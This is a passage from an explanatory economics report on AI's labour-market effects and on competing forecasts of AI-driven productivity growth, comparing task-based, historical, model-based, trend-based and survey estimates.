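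The count may also be too high, because some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Automation sounds better to investors than weak sales or overhiring. The drop to 1,200 in October is some evidence of this, because AI improved very quickly during 2026, and the announcements should have become more common if its abilities were the main reason for them. The Chinese financial site CFi, which summarised Goldman's report, says that companies now mostly cite market and economic conditions. The count could also be too low, since companies may avoid mentioning AI once the public becomes angry about lost jobs.

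Other job cuts rely on abilities that AI doesn't yet have or that the company hasn't put to use. The models available when Goldman's count begins were weak by today's standards. Even GPT-4o, released a year later, did worse than professionals on most of GDPval's office tasks. AI could already answer simple customer questions and write routine text, but many employers who cited AI for job cuts at that time must have been counting on later improvements.

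Some of those employers changed their minds. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and kept the jobs. Klarna also went back to hiring customer service staff. Two cases are too few to tell how often this happens, but a running total of announced layoffs overstates the lasting loss because it doesn't subtract jobs that companies later restore.

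People who lose their jobs to AI may struggle to find another. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that they take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. Experienced workers as a group are doing well in the payroll data, but the few who lose their jobs may be worse off than younger workers who lose theirs.

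### White-collar jobs that never appeared

A larger estimate of the jobs lost comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. Their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, extends the growth in white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 to the present and compares it with the actual number of jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, give the result:

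33.4 million expected − 31.9 million actual = 1.5 million missing jobs

The report attributes this to firms not hiring these workers in the first place, rather than dismissing them. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level work in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy had barely changed. The report also says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

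The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before, even without AI, expected employment would be about 1.1 million lower and most of the gap would disappear. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, used a different calculation for three sectors and reached a total twice as large. His *Three Million Missing Jobs* puts about two thirds of the shortfall in professional and business services, 735,000 jobs in finance, and only 246,000 in information, the sector closest to technology. If he is right, a slump among technology companies can't be the main explanation.

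Levanon also argues that if the cause were temporary, the gap would narrow as conditions return to normal, whereas it is widening. This is a fair argument against the pandemic explanation, but a gap measured against a rising trend widens whenever growth stays slow, whatever the reason. For example, it would also widen if companies moved office work to cheaper countries.

Recorded changes in employment are more reliable than the number of missing jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in Levanon's three sectors kept growing. Successful automation would let firms produce more with fewer people. But Luck argues in his study of productivity that firms had kept too many staff after the pandemic, and such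 firms could have done the same without AI.

### How quickly jobs are disappearing

The records rule out rapid replacement across the American economy so far. Total employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing in the ADP sample in 2026, and white-collar jobs have fallen by only about 2% since April 2023. Even among the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations, employment is shrinking by 3.8% a year, a rate at which it would take about 18 years to halve. Amodei's forecast allows one to five years for the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, so the decline would have to become much faster for it to come true.

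The records can't rule out a slow decline in entry-level hiring. In a profession where people work for 40 years and the same number join each year, hiring 20% fewer beginners for five years and keeping everyone else would shrink the workforce by only 2.5%. A change that small is easy to miss in a national total. Employers may not notice the loss until much later, when too few people have ten years of experience.

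Layoffs may also come later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs, which found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. A firm with growing sales can keep workers it no longer strictly needs, but has a much stronger reason to let them go when sales fall. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what employers will do in the next recession.

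## How economists and forecasters estimate when the gains will come

Payroll records and productivity statistics cover only the past, so economists and forecasters have to extrapolate to estimate when lasting gains will arrive. Economists look at how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity, add up what AI could save on individual tasks, or model the whole economy. Other forecasters extend the trend in AI's abilities or ask panels of experts. The results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to an economy growing by 15% a year in 2030. Much of the disagreement comes from a few inputs that nobody has measured well.

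### Electric motors and computers

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers to electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use David's work to explain the delay. In old factories, one shaft turned by water or steam drove all the machines, so similar machines had to stand together along it. An owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft gained little. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

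Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains appeared about a decade later. By Aghion and Bunel's figures, US labour productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007. Growth then slowed to 1.0%.

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth for about a decade if its effect is like that of computers in the United States, and 1.3 points if it is like that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. They expect this boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. They also worry about competition. They argue that the technology companies that grew with the computer boom later discouraged new rivals, and that some of these companies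 already control much of the data and computing that AI needs.

The estimated timing depends heavily on the starting date. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so they expect gains within a few years. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would put the gains in 2042, and counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in 2052. There is also a selection effect, because people compare AI with technologies that eventually produced gains and seldom with ones that disappointed.

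A related method projects AI's contribution from past investment instead of a single past invention. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London uses recent spending on software, research and data. His central estimate, according to a talk summary from the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, is that AI will add as much as one percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

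### How to tell a delay from a failure

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a theory of why the gains are delayed. Firms that adopt a major new technology have to redesign jobs, retrain people and build new processes. This work costs money immediately, but statisticians mostly don't count the new processes as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, when firms use what they have built.

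Suppose a firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million of goods a year. For three years it assigns five employees to reorganising its work around AI. The other 95 produce $9.5 million a year, so output per employee across the firm falls by 5%. In the fourth year the five return to their old jobs, and the new process makes everyone 8% more productive. Output rises to $10.8 million a year. The firm gave up $1.5 million of output over the first three years and now gains $0.8 million a year, so it comes out ahead only late in the fifth year.

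The official figures are misleading in both periods because they first omit the process that the five employees are building, and later count the gains from using it as pure efficiency, even though it is an asset the firm paid for. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

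A firm whose reorganisation fails has exactly the same figures for the first three years. Almost any disappointing result therefore fits the J-curve unless somebody specifies in advance what would count against it. One good test is whether firms that began reorganising in 2023 are pulling ahead of similar firms that began in 2025, as the theory predicts. It would also count against the theory if the five employees were still reorganising after six years, since their work would then look like a running cost.

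The J-curve theory is also limited at the national level, because reorganising can hold down productivity growth year after year only while firms put an ever larger share of their labour into it. If every firm diverts a constant 5% of its labour, the level of productivity stays lower but its growth rate recovers.

### Adding up the tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His 2024 calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that a small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving times that part's share of the economy. If road haulage is 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.2%. For AI, the sum is:

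productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took 20% of the economy's tasks as exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. He put the saving in labour costs at 27%, and labour's share of the cost of this work at 53.5%, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. The result is:

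4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

This is about 0.07 percentage points a year. An economy that grows by 2% a year gains as much in four months.

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and estimated a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs behind the two estimates. The last column below shows the result of changing one input at a time in Acemoglu's calculation.

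| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

None of these changes gives a large gain alone, but their effects multiply. The biggest increase has the weakest support, because Aghion and Bunel took the 60% from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require, while studies that rated individual tasks found about 20%. Their 40% saving includes the early Copilot trial with the simple web server. Acemoglu left that trial out because the task was too narrow.

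Aghion and Bunel's change to the share of tasks that are profitable to automate is easier to defend. Acemoglu takes his 23% from the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and assumes that costs stay the same. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about half within ten years. General-purpose models have since made many text tasks cheap to automate, so 23% now looks too low for office work.

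Other economists have extended the formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations, and more intensively. Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD add a model of how industries buy from each other and how spending moves between them. They expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth over a decade.

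*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a much higher result, but it misapplies the formula. It extrapolates from experiments with successive AI models and projects that workers will become 175% more productive at exposed tasks, on average over the decade. It multiplies this by an exposed share of 19.9% and a labour share of 57%, and gets a gain of about 20%. But costs can't fall by 175%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much costs 64% less per unit, which would bring the gain down to about 7%, or somewhat more if customers bought more of whatever became cheaper. The calculation also leaves out whether using AI is profitable.

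#### Estimates from records of use

Anthropic used records of what people do with its Claude models instead of the experiments. It had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without Claude's help, then added up the savings across the economy. It calculated that widespread use of existing models would raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for ten years.

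For this first estimate, Anthropic assumed that Claude had completed every task successfully. In its next analysis, which covered conversations from November 2025, the company multiplied each saving by the chance that Claude had done the task correctly. The estimate fell to 1.2 points a year for tasks in the Claude app and 1.0 for tasks that customers, mostly businesses, sent through their own software. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares Anthropic's work with Acemoglu's, puts the bottom of the company's range at 0.7.

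The correction is probably still too small, because it assumes a failure saves no time, when a failure usually wastes time. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 with AI, which succeeds 70% of the time. Saving 50 minutes on 70% of attempts gives an average saving of 35 minutes. The other 30% of attempts waste 10 minutes each, which lowers the average to 32. If the user also spends 20 minutes checking every result, the average saving is only 12 minutes. Records of conversations don't include the time people spend checking after they close the window.

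People also choose which tasks to give Claude. In Anthropic's data from the Claude app, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. In METR's tests, the same model had that success rate on tasks of about two hours. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to users breaking work into steps and partly to their choosing tasks they expect Claude to complete successfully. Savings on those tasks are a poor guide to the savings on tasks that nobody tried. On the other hand, most of the data came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026.

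Adding up the savings on individual tasks gives a rough estimate of the total gain but little information about when it will come. Acemoglu assumes the gain takes ten years, and dividing the total by ten spreads it evenly over the decade, though most of it might come at the end. The method also leaves out new products because it counts only savings on work that people already do.

### Models of a whole economy

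If AI takes over a large part of all work, it will also change wages, investment and what people buy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models these effects up to 2030 in three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. The inputs below are from the MIT Stone Center's list.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
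|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total factor productivity in 2030, compared with no AI | 0.7% higher | 3.1% higher | 13.4% higher |
| Output of the economy in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |

Output rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five workers in office and professional jobs is unemployed. The scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so the ordinary-looking statistics of 2026 are consistent with all of them.

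The model includes weak links, the tasks that hold up everything else. When AI makes one task cheaper, buyers can't simply use that task in place of the others. Leaving out equipment and assuming that workers can move freely between tasks, the strength of this effect in the model implies:

output compared with before = 1 ÷ (share of tasks unaffected + share sped up ÷ √speed-up)²

| Share of tasks sped up | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | No limit on speed |
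|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 times the output | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 6.8 times | 61 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times | No limit |

With half of all tasks automated, even infinitely fast AI would at most quadruple output. Making AI a thousand times as fast instead of ten times adds less output than automating another 40% of tasks. If weak links limit growth in this way, AI will improve much faster than the economy for a long period, and the economy will then grow very rapidly if the last human tasks are automated too.

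Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) focuses on how the economy might get to that point. In the model, some of each year's output pays for more computing, which lets AI automate more tasks. This raises output, leaving more to spend on computing the next year. This loop can keep speeding up growth as long as there are tasks left to automate.

GATE assumes that each tenfold increase in effective computing (which counts better software as well as more chips) automates about the same additional share of tasks. The crucial input is how much computing it would take to automate nearly everything. If effective computing grew tenfold every year, full automation would be six years away if it needed a million times today's amount, and twelve years away if it needed a trillion times. Nobody has observed an AI that can do every job, so no data can show which figure is closer. GATE uses this relationship between computing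 and automation for simplicity, and users can substitute another.

Models also differ on whether AI that speeds up research will lead to explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments. They think this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some ways in which research and automation reinforce each other. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

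All these models are better at showing what follows from an assumption than at predicting when the gains will come. Economists who reviewed Korinek and colleagues' work disagreed even about its range of scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and advanced robots.

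### Extending the trend in abilities

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses measures of ability such as METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will be able to do a researcher's or programmer's job. It then estimates how much the automated researchers would speed up progress. In its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027. The group's revised model in December 2025 put fully automated coding about three years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group expected partly automated research to speed up progress less.

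A simple version of the method shows how much the date depends on the assumed doubling time and success rate. In November 2026 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. Models would get there in mid-2028 at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 at METR's earlier pace of one every seven months. If the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, and the starting horizon is three hours, they would get there in autumn 2029 at the faster pace.

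These dates are much sooner than the ones from historical analogy, but they are estimates of when AI will have an ability, not of when the economy will gain from it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion, the spread of a technology through everyday work, sets the pace of economic change. A new model can reach all its users on the day of its release, but people and institutions adjust to it at about the same speed however well it scores on benchmarks.

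The process is even slower in dangerous work, because firms must gather evidence in small steps to avoid hurting anyone. Waymo, for example, has expanded from one limited area to another. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did.

Forecasters who expect faster change reply that AI agents, unlike electric motors, can use the same email, documents and software as a person working from home, so a firm may not need a new building or even a new process. Agents can also help with any redesign, and new firms can start without old habits. The rewrite of Bun shows that some work requires little adjustment, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals or insurance offices, which can't check most of their work with automatic tests.

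The two sides make different predictions about the lag between an ability and its use. If the lag is always three years, the abilities of late 2026 will affect the economy in late 2029, and the gains will be late but just as large. If agents help firms adopt them, the lag should shrink with each generation of models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if the lag stays long even when the models are very good. The time firms take to move from a pilot to regular use would be more useful to track than another test score.

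Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about AI's abilities but have doubts about growth. They point out that growth of only 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years, and 16.6% would make it ten times as large. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than the double-digit rates that people at AI companies often predict.

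For growth to reach double digits, they argue, all of these would have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, instead of on personal services or scarce goods.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

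If each of the five had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. They are not independent, since explosive research would probably speed up automation too, so the real chance could be higher. Moll and Imas have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is easy to score, but winning it would not show that their baseline was right, because they would win even if growth reached 12%.

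### Asking the experts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but they expected the US economy to grow by only about 2.5% a year. Most official and private forecasts are closer to 2%.

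The economists' reasons were that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, human work slows some industries, and power plants and data centres take years to build. They also expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset part of the gain.

The economists put the chance of very rapid progress at 14%. In that scenario, AI in 2030 runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. The median economist forecast that growth under this scenario would be only 3.5% a year up to 2050, less than Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline without assuming such rapid progress. Either the economists believe in very strong bottlenecks, or they found the scenario hard to take seriously. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 was wide, from 1% to 7%.

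Experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about when it would arrive. Faster progress in AI may therefore not bring their forecasts closer together, though it does make some of them look dated. The scenario the economists thought most likely for 2030, with a 47% probability, included AI completing coding tasks that take a person five days. By November 2026, the best models could already do tasks of that length about half the time. The other parts of the scenario, such as robots that find their way around homes, have to be judged on separate evidence.

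Nobody can score the panel's forecasts for 2030 yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored its 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, which suggests that expertise in a subject was no great advantage. Both groups expected AI to succeed in mathematics later than it did. The tournament covered risks such as pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so it is a weak test of anyone's ability to predict growth.

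The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel that answers new questions and updates its answers to old ones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth round, published in June. Those updates concern AI's abilities and its general impact on society. A repeat of the economic survey would show whether the agents of 2026 have changed economists' views about growth.

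The public expects more from AI than the economists do. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, then put the median answers into their model. According to Anthropic, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with output 10% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. But respondents didn't forecast growth, so this figure depends on the model as much as on their answers.

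### Whether the investment can pay for itself

A gain is durable only if it lasts after somebody has paid for the computing, the supervision and the replacement of worn-out equipment. For the companies that buy the chips, a rough test is:

yearly revenue needed = cost of equipment ÷ (years it lasts × share of revenue left to pay for it)

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years. It has to recover $20 billion a year. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of its revenue, it needs $40 billion of revenue a year.

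| Change in assumptions | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None | $40 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $67 billion |
| Only a quarter of revenue is left | $80 billion |
| Investors want a 10% yearly return | $53 billion |

Chips can lose their commercial value before they break, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A company must then keep buying new ones. If it spends $100 billion every year, the cost of the equipment it owns builds up until it needs $200 billion of revenue a year. Longer-lasting chips delay that point but don't reduce the revenue needed.

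In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year. If all of it went on equipment that lasts five years, that one year's spending would require about $260 billion in annual revenue. OpenAI's sales were running at a little over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025.

The comparison exaggerates the gap. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and the four companies also use their equipment for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services. They don't report AI revenue in a way that outsiders can add up. AI companies' sales have grown very quickly since then. But some of the revenue that cloud companies report comes from AI developers spending their investors' money, and that spending doesn't show that any customers are getting their money's worth.

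Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026. On the same assumptions, one year of that extra spending requires another $200 billion of revenue annually, equivalent to about 830 million people each paying $20 a month for a subscription. If the companies sustained the extra spending, the additional revenue needed would grow to $1 trillion a year.

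Whether customers will pay that much depends partly on how much supervision AI needs. The invented insurance office with 10,000 requests a month spent $6.35 on a request that cost $15 by hand, and 85 cents of that went on AI. The supplier could charge up to $9.50 a request before the office would lose money by using AI. The office with 1,000 requests a month spent $14.50 a request on review, repairs and upkeep alone, so it would pay at most 50 cents a request for the AI. Cheaper supervision would therefore let customers pay suppliers more, but competition between suppliers would hold prices down and leave more of the gain with customers.

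Investors can lose money while the economy gains. Much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s telecoms boom stayed useful after the companies that laid it went bankrupt. After an AI bust, the chips would be less useful than the cable was because they lose their value within years, but the software and working methods that people develop with them would survive.

A sudden stop in AI spending would still hurt the economy. Most macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey, published in December 2026, didn't expect a recession soon, and the most common answer for when the next would start was 2029 or later. But they named a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause. Econbrowser adds that such a collapse would be hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up a third to a half of the S&P 500's value.

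### The estimates side by side

The estimates below measure different things, so they can't simply be ranked. Labour productivity and total output include the effect of extra equipment, but total factor productivity does not. "Points" are percentage points added to yearly growth.

| Method | Estimate | Date | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy with computers or electricity | Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Ten years | 0.8 to 1.3 points of productivity growth |
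| Past investment in software and data | Haskel, in MS2Discovery | Undated | Long run | Up to 1 point of labour productivity growth in the US, 0.3 in Europe |
| Adding up tasks | Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | 0.07 points of total factor productivity growth |
| Adding up tasks | Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Ten years | 0.68 points of total factor productivity growth |
| Adding up tasks and linking industries | Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 2024 | Ten years | 0.3 to 0.9 points of total factor productivity growth |
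| Adding up tasks from records of use | Anthropic | Data from November 2025 | Ten years | 1.0 to 1.2 points of labour productivity growth, after counting failures |
| Growth model | Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | To 2030 | Output 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI |
| Trend in abilities | METR's horizons, extended | November 2026 | To a working year at 50% success | Mid-2028 to early 2030, for the ability only |
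| Judgement about diffusion and bottlenecks | Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10 to 15 years | Total growth of 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline |
| Panel of economists | Forecasting Research Institute | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2030 | Total growth of about 2.5% a year |
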